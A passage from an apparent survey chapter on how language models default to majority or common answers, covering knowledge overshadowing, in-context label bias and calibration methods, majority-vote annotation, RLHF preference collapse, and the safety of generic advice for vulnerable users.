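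Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe *knowledge overshadowing*, in which one condition in a question suppresses another and the model gives an answer that fits only the first. They observed it even in models trained only on true statements. It is a majority default in the strict sense, because the suppressed condition is decisive evidence and the model fails to use it. They trace it partly to imbalance in the training data and interpret it as overgeneralisation, in which the model applies patterns learned from common cases to rare ones.

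*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that the error rate follows a log-linear law. For popularity it has the form

error rate = *a* + *b* × log₁₀ *P*

where *P* is the popularity of the common knowledge relative to the rarer knowledge, and *a* and *b* are constants to be fitted. Each tenfold increase in *P* therefore adds the same number of percentage points. Suppose a model gets 20% of questions like the Brazilian one wrong when the common fact appears 5 times as often as the rare one, and 35% when it appears 50 times as often. Then *b* is 15 points, and the law predicts an error rate of 50% at 500 to 1. (The percentages are invented for the illustration.) A straight line of this kind can hold only over a limited range, because an error rate can't pass 100%.

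The other two quantities in the law are relative length and model size. The effect of model size is surprising because larger models know more rare facts. The paper's explanation is that whatever makes a model better at generalising from the popular pattern also makes it more likely to apply that pattern where it doesn't hold. The two findings are compatible if a larger model stores more rare facts but generalises more readily from a common fact when it competes with a rare one.

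### Knowing a fact without using it

To tell whether a model lacks knowledge or fails to use it, researchers have to test what it knows. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which of two rivers is longer, and similar questions about cities, mountains and seven other kinds of thing. They also asked each model for the two numbers separately, such as the rivers' lengths, and checked whether its comparison agreed with them.

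Every model would have scored substantially higher by comparing the numbers it gave than it did by answering the comparison question directly. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but made worse comparisons. When an answer contained several numbers, the researchers used the one closest to the truth, which slightly overstates the models' knowledge.

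Researchers tested three cues that models might follow when asked which of two items is larger: which item came first in the question, which was more popular (judged by page views), and which had a name closer in meaning to words like "longest". Larger items tend to be more famous, so they built a balanced set of questions in which each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the others. They then divided a model's accuracy when a cue pointed to the right answer by its accuracy when the cue pointed to the wrong one. For popularity, this ratio was about 1.1 to 1.25. At a ratio of 1.2, a model that is right 60% of the time when the smaller item is more famous would be right 72% of the time when the larger item is. The order of the two names mattered more, with a ratio of almost 2 for one small model. Order is unrelated to how often the items appear in the training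 text, so frequency explains only part of these errors.

Popularity is sometimes a useful clue to the right answer. In the original data, the more popular of two cities had the larger population 63% of the time, and for countries the figure was 68%. A model that is uncertain about both populations should therefore give popularity some weight. For chemical elements, however, the more popular one had the higher atomic number only 24% of the time, because light elements like carbon and oxygen are better known.

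The largest models behaved somewhat like this. They tended to rely on their own numbers when these were accurate and far apart, and on the cues when the numbers were unreliable. The smallest made no such distinction. Letting three of the models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, and the three cues then had almost no effect on the answers of the two larger ones. Even so, in some of the written reasoning, the model appeared to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it. The study doesn't cover frontier models, which are much larger.

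### When the prompt contradicts memory, and when it is silent

The model has to answer the river questions from memory alone. Often the prompt also contains information, which may contradict what the model remembers. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested this in *ClashEval*, with over 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records. They altered the answer in a supporting document, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly, and gave the document to six models, including GPT-4o. The models abandoned their own correct answer for the document's wrong one more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the altered answer was wildly off, and more often when they had been unsure of their own answer. Both differences are in the right direction, because a model should rely less on a document when the document's claim is implausible or when the model is more confident in its own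 answer.

So models don't always answer from memory, and in 2024 they, if anything, disregarded it too readily. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, found a more specific pattern in recent models. They named characters in short invented texts after 995 public figures and asked three models to record each character's occupation, age, country and gender from the text alone, with "cannot determine" among the options. For comparison, they used the same texts with other names, including made-up ones. Each model received 121,594 different prompts.

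When the text contradicted what the model had learned about the celebrity, for instance by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, no model ever gave the celebrity's details. This test is relatively easy because the instructions were to use only the text, and a plumber can share a name with a singer, so the text and what the model had learned can both be true. A conflict is harder to handle when the text closely resembles a familiar case but differs in one detail, as in the altered medical cases discussed in a later section.

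The models differed when the text contained no relevant information. Given a sentence about Sheryl Crow's long walks and vegetable garden, GPT-5.6 Luna recorded her occupation as entertainment. For celebrities, it filled in the occupation 17.0% of the time, the age bracket 14.9% and the country 6.8%. It never filled these in for made-up names. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always answered "cannot determine" to these three questions. Models can therefore avoid this shortcut, and a result from one model out of three is weak evidence about language models in general.

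Of Luna's unsupported labels, 98.6% were true of the celebrity, so checking them against an encyclopedia would have revealed almost no errors. But if the text were about someone else with the same name, that person would get the celebrity's occupation and age. A famous name almost always refers to the famous person in the training text, but it may well refer to someone else in a job application. As with the specialist clinic in the first section, a base rate learned in one population is wrong in another.

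Frequency seems to partly affect which names trigger the shortcut, though the evidence is indirect. Luna filled in occupations in 30.7% of cases for people whose Wikipedia page views were steady, but in 7.3% for people whose views came in a single spike. The total number of views made no clear difference.

A warning in the prompt that annotators with low accuracy would be removed from the project raised Luna's rate for occupations from 17.0% to 25.7%, and a promised bonus for every specific label raised it to 29.3%. Telling Luna that the person was not the famous namesake reduced the rate to zero, as did removing the name.

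A name can also influence a model that doesn't write down any remembered fact. Wang and Song had the models rate job applicants for leadership on a scale from 1 to 10, based on notes that mentioned only hobbies. Gemini had filled in nothing from memory, but it rated applicants with a celebrity's name 0.28 points higher on average than those with ordinary names, who averaged 1.08.

### Questions with two credible answers

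All these tests assume one correct answer. For many obscure facts, respectable sources disagree, and a model may have learned only the version that more of them repeat. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, built the benchmark ElephantBench to measure this. They searched web pages that developers' quality filters would normally discard, looking for pairs that gave incompatible answers about the same thing. They kept a disagreement only if independent sources supported both sides. The benchmark has 1,094 questions, based on about 400 separate disagreements. The models had no access to the web, and the prompt told them to give every value they remembered if sources differed.

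The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions, gave only one for 45.3%, and failed on the remaining 2.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did almost as well, at about 50% each. At least on these questions, the strongest models now rarely fail completely, but they still lack or omit one account in nearly half of the cases. Many of those replies would probably have counted as correct on an ordinary quiz that accepts a single answer.

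To see whether frequency was responsible, Pan and colleagues counted the documents supporting each account in a public collection of web text. They then estimated how the models' results varied with each count while holding the other fixed:

| One standard deviation more documents for | Both accounts | Only one | Neither, or a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| the more common account | −4.0 points | +14.2 points | −10.2 points |
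| the less common account | +15.1 points | −15.4 points | +0.3 points |

Models are more likely to know a fact at all when there is more text about the common account, and more likely to know both sides when there is more text about the rarer one. If this relationship is causal, adding text about the rarer account would help more than collecting more text in the same proportions. But it is only a correlation, and the public collection is a proxy for the models' training data, which most developers don't disclose.

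Size helps with both problems, though unequally. From the smallest Qwen3.5 model (2 billion parameters) to the largest (397 billion), failures fell from 81% to 8.5% of answers and complete answers rose from 1.7% to 32%. One-sided answers also rose, from 17% to 59%, because the largest model could recall at least one account of many more facts. On questions where the models recalled something correct, the smallest gave both accounts 9% of the time and the largest 35%. This does not fit well with a general rule that larger models suppress rarer knowledge more, although recalling two versions on request is a different task from taking the year into account in a question about Brazil.

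Leaving out the rarer account is sometimes acceptable. One of the questions concerns a vote in New Zealand's parliament, and its two answers are an early tally and a corrected one. Most people would want only the corrected figure. It is less clear which source to believe about the founding year of a bank or the price of a phone, and a reader who sees only one number, stated confidently, can't tell that the sources disagree.

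The models had learned some of the accounts that their answers left out. Allowing GPT-5.6 Sol to reason at length raised its share of complete answers by 14 percentage points, without any new information. In very small models, reasoning occasionally made answers less complete. Asked when Frederick Douglass was born, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 gave 1818 and added that some sources suggest 1817. With reasoning on, it gave only 1818 and added that biographies and official records consistently confirm it.

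## How the examples and label names in a prompt bias the answer

People often use a language model as a classifier without fine-tuning it. They describe the task in a prompt and pick the label word that the model rates most likely to come next. A prompt for sorting film reviews might contain "Subpar acting" with the label "Negative", "Beautiful film" with the label "Positive", and then a new review, "Amazing". If the model rates "Positive" more likely than "Negative" as the next word, the review is classified as positive. Learning a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters, is called *in-context learning*.

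The examples in a prompt should only show the model what the task is, but both they and the choice of label words also make some labels more likely, regardless of what the new review contains. This kind of preference is called a *label bias*.

### Three biases in GPT-3

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a small version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and changed nothing but their order. Its accuracy on new reviews ranged from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%. They traced this instability to three biases:

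- *Majority-label bias* favours labels that are frequent among the examples. In a fact quiz with four examples, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four example answers, although the correct answer did so only 24.7% of the time.
- *Recency bias* favours labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and one negative one, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
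- *Common-token bias* favours words that are frequent in pretraining text. On a dataset with equal numbers of 14 topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Majority-label bias is the easiest of these biases to defend. If someone drew the examples at random from the cases the model will face, the share of each label is evidence about its base rate, whereas the order of shuffled examples carries no information. Four examples are weak evidence, though, and the film reviews were half positive and half negative, so inferring an uneven base rate from the prompt was wrong here.

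*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) classifies label biases by their source. *Vanilla-label bias* comes from the label words themselves and includes common-token bias. *Context-label bias* comes from the prompt, including the choice and order of its examples. The paper adds a third type, *domain-label bias*, which comes from the kind of text to be classified. For example, medical descriptions mostly concern people with health problems, so medical vocabulary may make a model more likely to answer "sick" than "healthy", even when the notes describe a healthy patient.

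One demonstration used a set of tweets that a model had to label "hate" or "neutral". The open model GPT-J favored neither label when given random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 95% when given a meaningless string of random words from the tweets. Identity words had a similar effect on the toxicity classifiers, but here the effect comes from associations learned in pretraining.

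### Dividing out the bias

Three correction methods rest on the same idea. They estimate how strongly the model favours each label in general and divide by that estimate:

score(*y*) = P(*y* | *x*, *C*) / B(*y*)

Here *x* is the input, *C* is the rest of the prompt, and B(*y*) is the estimated bias toward label *y*. The methods all choose the label with the highest score but differ in how they estimate B(*y*). In an invented example, a model labeling a medical note gives "sick" a probability of 70% and "healthy" 30%.

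*Contextual calibration*, from Zhao and colleagues, replaces the note with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". In practice, they averaged over three such inputs. If the model gives "sick" 60% and "healthy" 40% for "N/A", the scores are 0.70/0.60 = 1.17 for "sick" and 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 for "healthy". Rescaling the scores to add up to 1 gives 61% for "sick", so the answer stays the same.

*Domain-context calibration*, from Fei and colleagues, makes jumbles of random words from the task's own unlabelled texts, each as long as an average text, and averages the model's label probabilities over 20 of them. If medical jumbles average 80% for "sick" and 20% for "healthy", dividing an original prediction of 70% and 30% by those averages gives scores of 0.88 and 1.50. Rescaling the scores to add up to 100% lowers "sick" to 37%, so the answer changes to "healthy".

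*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) uses the model's average prediction over a batch of real notes as B(*y*), so it needs no artificial input. A running average can refine B(*y*) as more notes arrive. If the average for "sick" is 75%, this note's calibrated probability of "sick" is 44%, so the answer is again "healthy".

Contextual calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on a news-topic task from 43.9% to 73.9% with no examples in the prompt. Fei and colleagues found that domain-context calibration added up to 37 points of macro-F1 on the datasets with the most domain-label bias. Macro-F1 is the average of per-class scores, each combining the share of the class's cases that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct.

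But "N/A" is not always neutral. When a task asks whether a sentence answers a question, replacing both with "N/A" produces two identical texts, which a model tends to judge a match. On one such task, contextual calibration cut the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, the smaller of two Google models, from 81.2% to 56.9%. Zhou and colleagues' averages over 13 tasks, many of them with paired texts, were as follows:

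| Correction | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 75.2% |
| Contextual | 62.4% | 77.8% |
| Domain-context | 65.0% | 76.9% |
| Batch | 74.4% | 81.1% |

"Calibration" has another meaning in most of machine learning. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) defines a model as calibrated if its predictions of 70% come true about 70% of the time. Removing label bias can make a model less calibrated in this sense when some labels are more common than others, because all three methods aim for a model that favours no label on average.

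The disease from the first section has a base rate of 1%, so a patient with a finding whose likelihood ratio is 20 has a 17% chance of having it. A model that gives this probability, and whose predictions average 1% over the batch, needs no correction. Batch calibration would still divide the patient's odds of 20 to 99 by 1 to 99, the odds for the batch average. The result is 20 to 1, or 95%, which is base-rate neglect. Anyone who knows the true base rate can multiply it back in, but the methods don't supply it.

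Developers often choose the examples most similar to the new case. The labels of those examples are evidence about the new case, so the majority label among them deserves some weight. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) warns that subtracting the supposed bias here can lower both accuracy and calibration.

### Why accuracy can rise while the bias stays

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, pointed out that researchers had mostly judged these corrections by accuracy, which does not show how much bias is left. They used two direct measures. The first compares the model's average probability for each of *K* labels, p̄(*y*), with an even split:

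BiasScore = ½ Σ |p̄(*y*) − 1/*K*|

They average over the cases of each true label first, so that an unbalanced test set does not distort the result. The second, the relative standard deviation (RSD), measures how unevenly accuracy is spread over the labels:

RSD = √[(1/*K*) Σ (acc(*y*) − acc)²] / acc

Here acc(*y*) is the accuracy on cases whose true label is *y*, and acc is the overall accuracy. A model that assigns "yes" a probability of 55% on every question has a BiasScore of 0.05. But it always answers "yes", so its RSD on balanced data is 1.

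Suppose a model is right on 80% of the "yes" cases and 40% of the "no" cases, and an improved version is right on 100% and 50%. With equal numbers of each case, accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, but RSD stays at 0.33. A correction that made both of the original model's accuracies 60% would remove the disparity without raising overall accuracy.

Reif and Schwartz tested ten open models on 279 tasks. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions were more accurate and had a lower RSD, but their BiasScore was often higher. Fine-tuning on 16 examples had the same effects. The models had become more confident about some labels than others, which is harmless if the extra confidence is in correct answers but could cause errors on harder cases.

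Contextual calibration made the bias of instruction-trained models worse, perhaps because such models rarely see inputs like "N/A" in training. Reif and Schwartz therefore estimated the bias from the examples already in the prompt, removing each one in turn and having the model label it. With 8 or 16 examples, this worked better than either older method they tested, but the relative standard deviation (RSD) of accuracy across labels was still considerable.

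### How much survives in newer models

Label bias is still common in small open models. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) tested 12 models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Falcon 3 families and found less of it in larger and instruction-trained versions. The base Llama 3.1 8B scored 59.0% on simple reading questions, and subtracting its average preference for "yes" or "no" raised this to 87.9%. The instruction-trained version scored 86.6% with no correction. When Bhatt and Ivanova reused a correction with a different prompt format or a different model, it kept most of its benefit only about one time in ten.

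The position of the examples still matters, but less in large models. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, gained up to 6 points in ten open models by placing the examples at the start of the prompt. On complex tasks, position affected the largest models only marginally. The length of label words can also bias the answer, as their frequency does, according to *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), and older corrections handle long labels poorly.

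The evidence on unbalanced examples is mixed. In 197 two-label tasks with eight examples each, Reif and Schwartz found little effect until at least seven of the eight had the same label. But *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) found that when GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged medical images, they predicted disease more often as more of the examples were positive, and the effect was nearly linear. Task difficulty may explain the difference. When a model can't tell much from an image, it rightly relies more on the base rate suggested by the examples.

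The best test of recent frontier models is *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, by Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026). They asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about what follows from sentences with words like "probably" and "might". They scored each model by its accuracy on questions with the answer "yes" or on questions with the answer "no", whichever was lower. Only nine models scored above 50%, and Hasan and colleagues conclude that the older finding of label bias "has not aged out".

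The smallest models clearly have a fixed preference for one answer. On questions without negation, Qwen3 0.6B was right 99.7% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and 3.0% when it was "no". Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89% and 87% on the same questions, which suggests little or no fixed preference. Its low overall score of 57% came from negated questions, where it answered "no" about three quarters of the time whichever answer was right.

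The wording of the negation also affected the answers. Opus 4.7 answered "yes" to 10% of questions that began "Is it incorrect" or "Is it invalid", and to 66% when they began "Is it not correct" or "Is it not valid". The correct answer was "yes" for about a quarter of the questions in both versions. Some of these errors may be misunderstandings, because "Is it not correct that...?" can invite agreement. Hasan and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so their results show that label bias persists in direct answers, but not whether it survives when a model reasons at length.

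### Weighing evidence against a majority in the prompt

A model that follows majorities among examples might also count votes when the evidence in a prompt conflicts. Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models*, tested this by having models fill gaps in a database of the world's languages. The models predicted whether a language has a certain feature, such as a particular class of sounds. The prompt listed the language's other features, that feature's value in five related languages and five geographic neighbours, and the vote counts.

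With all this evidence, Llama-3.1-70B reached a macro-F1 of 0.909 on 1,200 cases. A majority vote of the related languages, the neighbours or the correlated features scored between 0.735 and 0.770. In the 10.2% of cases where the related languages and the neighbours voted differently, Llama scored 0.893, compared with 0.459 to 0.538 for the votes. The votes were bound to do badly there, because when two disagree on a yes-or-no question, one must be wrong. But Llama's score shows that it usually followed the right evidence.

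The one correlated feature in the prompt suggested that the language Awadhi lacks the feature in question, but Llama correctly predicted that Awadhi has it, as do four of the five relatives and all five neighbours. Llama could also give too much weight to how close a language is. For Garo, it wrongly predicted a type of consonant that four of five relatives and four of five neighbours lack.

The prompt made the task easier by stating that a minority value may be right if the evidence supports it better. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored only 0.535 with the same evidence, so model size also mattered. Given only the language's name, family and region, the large model scored 0.465, well below the 0.653 from always choosing each feature's most common value. So a model can weigh evidence in its prompt well even if it estimates base rates poorly from memory.

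### Why one correction for every case leaves shortcuts in place

With two labels, dividing by B(*y*) subtracts the same number *b* from the log-odds of every case. This works when the bias is the same for every case. A shortcut instead adds an amount λ(*s*) that depends on a cue *s* in the input, as in the earlier example of paralegals and attorneys:

corrected log-odds = log-odds from the content + λ(*s*) − *b*

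There λ was −2.94 for men and +2.94 for women, so the results for otherwise identical biographies of a man and a woman differed by 5.88. Subtracting any *b* from both leaves this difference unchanged. Setting *b* to −2.94 would make the men's results correct and the women's twice as wrong. If the batch has equal numbers of men and women, the two shifts roughly cancel, and batch calibration may detect no bias to remove.

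Subtracting a constant also leaves the ranking of cases unchanged. The maths graders that ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one about 6 times in 100 would do so just as rarely after calibration. Changing the ranking requires a correction that varies with the case, such as averaging over versions with different cues. A later section uses calibration as a baseline for this averaging.

Examples in a prompt can create this kind of bias. Xu and colleagues gave models photographs of skin lesions in which the share of malignant examples differed between patients with light and dark skin. The models' predictions for new patients then shifted with skin tone, with a gap of up to 30 percentage points between the groups. The gap between men and women was closer to 10 points in chest X-rays, where the models were worse at recognising the patient's sex.

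Balancing the examples within each group removed the false difference in base rates but did not always make predictions equal. Without examples, GPT-4o's predictions showed almost no gap between skin tones. When given examples with the same malignancy rate in both groups, it predicted cancer about 10 percentage points more often for patients with dark skin, although the true rates in the test set were equal.

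## How pooled human judgments favour majority views in labels and advice

A model can learn to favour common answers even when the people who labelled its training data made no mistakes. People often disagree about whether a comment is offensive or which of two answers is better, and developers usually merge their judgments into a single label or score before training. Merging can erase a view that a sizeable minority holds.

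### Majority votes

Suppose three of five annotators call a comment harmless and two call it offensive. A majority vote labels it "harmless", just as it would if all five had agreed. A classifier trained on the separate judgments of many such comments does best by giving "offensive" a probability of 40%, while one trained on the majority labels does best by giving it a probability of zero.

Larger panels of labellers can favour the majority view even more. If 20% of people would find a certain kind of comment offensive, the majority of a randomly chosen panel will label it offensive about 10% of the time with three people and 6% with five. This is useful if the disagreement is random error, because voting cancels such errors out. But if the same people consistently object to something that others don't notice or mind, voting removes real information.

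When annotators disagree, it is often hard to tell whether the minority label reflects a different view or a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts that were each judged by three annotators. It focuses on posts where the annotators split two to one between "hateful" and "offensive". BERT classifiers trained on the majority labels were overconfident on these posts, where confidence was least justified. But with three annotators, a split may only mean that one of them misread the post.

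Some disagreement reflects inconsistent judgments rather than stable differences in values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency was also biased in particular directions, so collecting more judgments of the same kind would not average it out.

One alternative to voting is to predict what each annotator would say. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes a model with a separate output for every annotator. If one person has a lower threshold for sarcasm than the others, the model can learn that threshold as a consistent pattern instead of treating it as noise. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues let the developer allocate jury seats to annotators with particular characteristics. Their system repeatedly draws jurors who fit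 the description, predicts how each would vote and combines the results. Somebody still has to decide whose judgments count, but specifying the jury makes that decision visible.

These methods need a record of who gave each label and enough labels from each person to learn from. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators who tend to agree, so a model can learn from each group's combined labels.

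### How preference training enlarges a majority

Disagreement also matters when developers train a model to give answers that people like. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers fit a *reward model* that gives every answer *y* a score r(*y*), then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual reward model assumes that

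P(people prefer A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

This means that the difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds:

r(A) − r(B) = log [P / (1 − P)]

If 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B, their scores differ by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The scores preserve these proportions but not who preferred which answer. They would be the same if every person chose A 70% of the time.

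The next step can turn this modest difference into near unanimity. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a weight β times the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analyse the known solution, which for two answers is

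final odds of A to B = starting odds × e^[(r(A) − r(B))/β]

This has the same form as Bayes' rule in odds, with the starting model in place of the base rate and the reward in place of the evidence. A small β makes the reward count for more. In the example, the last factor is (0.7/0.3)^(1/β), which is 2.33 when β is 1 and about 4,800 when β is 0.1. The model's final probability of answering A is then as follows:

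| Penalty weight β | Starting model gives A 50% | Starting model gives A 90% | Starting model gives A 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | more than 99.99% | 99.8% |

The model reproduces the 70/30 split when β is 1 and the starting model is equally likely to answer A or B. Real starting models are rarely so balanced, because pretraining has already made some answers more likely than others. With β at 1, a model that was much more likely to answer B before this training would still mostly answer B afterwards, although most people prefer A. With β at 0.1, the trained model would almost always answer A from any of these starting points.

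Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case *preference collapse*. They show that it can happen even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so better reward models alone can't prevent it. They also cite Santurkar and colleagues, who found that language models often gave the dominant opinion a probability above 99%.

Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a term that rewards spreading probability over several answers. In theory, the trained model then matches the reward model's proportions exactly. In practice, they had to limit this term to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model, to avoid meaningless text. With β at 1, the remedy reduced the divergence between Llama-2-7B's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, where 0 is a perfect match.

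These measurements compare the probabilities of particular texts rather than opinions. The starting model often gave nearly all the probability to one of two sampled answers. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length was partly responsible, since each added word makes a text less probable. Two answers of different lengths may express the same view, so the figures could overstate how many views a model has lost.

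Matching the proportions isn't always a good goal either. Suppose a model knows nothing about its users, 70% of whom want A and 30% B. If it always answers A, 70% of them get what they want. If it answers A at random 70% of the time and B otherwise, only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% do. Collapse to the majority answer is harmful when someone needs to know the range of opinion. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know what share of customers wants each. Collapse is also harmful if it leaves the model unable to switch to B for a user who has given a good reason to want it.

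### Raters' taste for familiar text

People who compare answers also tend to prefer familiar wording, which can narrow a model's output further. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias* and write the reward as

r(*y*) = r_true(*y*) + α log π_ref(*y*)

Here r_true(*y*) is the answer's real quality, π_ref(*y*) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and α is the strength of the bias. To estimate α, they used a dataset in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model was used to measure typicality.

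With this reward, the solution for the trained model raises the starting model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. If two answers are equally good and the starting model favours one by 2 to 1, an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1 give an exponent of 6.7 and final odds of about 100 to 1. A small initial preference can therefore decide almost every answer when the options are equally good. These odds are only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

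Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A familiar phrasing may be clearer, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that text chosen to be improbable is often defective, so some of what α measures may be a reasonable preference. The same paper found that training after pretraining makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it judges other texts. A model that rarely produces unusual answers therefore won't necessarily reject them when judging.

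Models can often still give less typical answers. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several responses and the probability of each, instead of a single response, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. The probabilities may not be essential, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for many answers without them worked about as well.

### Training for more than one group

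Asking for more answers does not correct a reward model that has learned only the majority's preferences. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved a lower bound on how far a model trained with one pooled reward falls short of a group's preferences. The bound rises as the group gets smaller and its preferences become more distinctive.

They then fitted a single reward model to choices from two simulated groups with different tastes, and checked how often it picked the answer each group preferred. The last column below weights their two accuracies by the size of each group:

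| Majority to minority users | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority 10 to 1, the reward model is less accurate than chance for the minority, but its average accuracy over all users is as high as when the groups were equal in size.

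MaxMin-RLHF uses several reward models. It assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits each model to its assigned users, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. At each step of training the language model, it then optimizes for the group with the lowest reward. In one comparison, GPT-4 judged the trained models' answers against the untuned model's according to each group's preferences. The model trained on a pooled 10 to 1 mixture of majority and minority preferences won 55.1% of the time for the majority and 45.1% for the minority. The MaxMin model won 57.5% and 60.0% of the time, respectively.

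This comparison probably overstates the method's advantage, because Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have fitted MaxMin's reward models to equal numbers of users from each group. Pooled training on equal groups had win rates of 56.0% and 52.0%, which leaves a smaller advantage for MaxMin. GPT-4 also acted as the annotators, and there were only 50 test prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

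MaxMin works best when preferences are compatible. In an earlier test, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and MaxMin produced reviews that were both. If the groups want opposite things, one model can't satisfy everybody. In the 70/30 example, serving the worse-off group as well as possible would mean giving each answer about half the time, if both groups care equally. Only about 50% of users would then get the answer they want, compared with 70% if the model always answered A.

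Personalisation avoids this conflict by giving different users different answers. Learning a separate reward model for each person would require too much data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that researchers instead describe each person's taste with a few numbers, which they estimate from a handful of choices. Developers can also use AI simulations of people to label comparisons cheaply, but the simulations are less accurate for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) therefore direct limited human feedback to where it should improve the data most, giving extra weight to people whose preferences the data represents poorly.

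Most of this work is still at the research stage. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that developers have not yet applied such methods to widely available models.

### Advice given without knowing the user

Training that favours what suits most people can produce poor advice for everyone else. Such advice counts as a majority default only if the prompt contained evidence against the common answer, such as details of the user's circumstances. Without that evidence, the usual advice may have been the best guess.

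Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much the safety of such advice can vary between users. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about money and health, with no personal details. Professionals wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and illness. Another model, o3, then rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, both with and without the user's profile.

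Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". The same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users and 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability. The pattern was similar across all three models and both subjects. No human experts checked the ratings on a large scale, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) found similar drops in real conversations. In one, advice to eat common healthy foods went from the safest score to the least safe once the judge knew the user's health profile.

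Kempermann and colleagues also tried adding one, three or five personal facts to the question. In one version they chose the facts professionals considered most relevant, and in another the facts users said they were most likely to mention. Neither version fully closed the gap. The judge still knew more about the user than the model did, so the remaining gap reflects both facts the model never received and facts it received but failed to use.

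In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues gave models a full user profile, which makes the effect of user information easier to see. Their benchmark, PENGUIN, has 14,000 scenarios in seven areas such as health, careers and relationships. Each pairs a question, such as whether to leave a partner of five years, with up to ten facts about the user, including age, income and emotional state. Adding these facts raised the average score of six models from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5.

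So models use much of the information they are given about a user. But the score partly measures how well an answer fits the user's situation, and an answer is unlikely to fit a situation the model wasn't given. The increase in the score therefore doesn't show that the original advice was reckless, or that the improved advice took every important fact into account.

The problem also appears in advice on privacy, safety and security. *HelpBench* (2026) found such advice good overall, but about one answer in ten was potentially problematic or harmful, often because the model had not paid enough attention to context. One solution is for the model to ask for missing details, which a later section covers.

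### Advice that ignores what the user said

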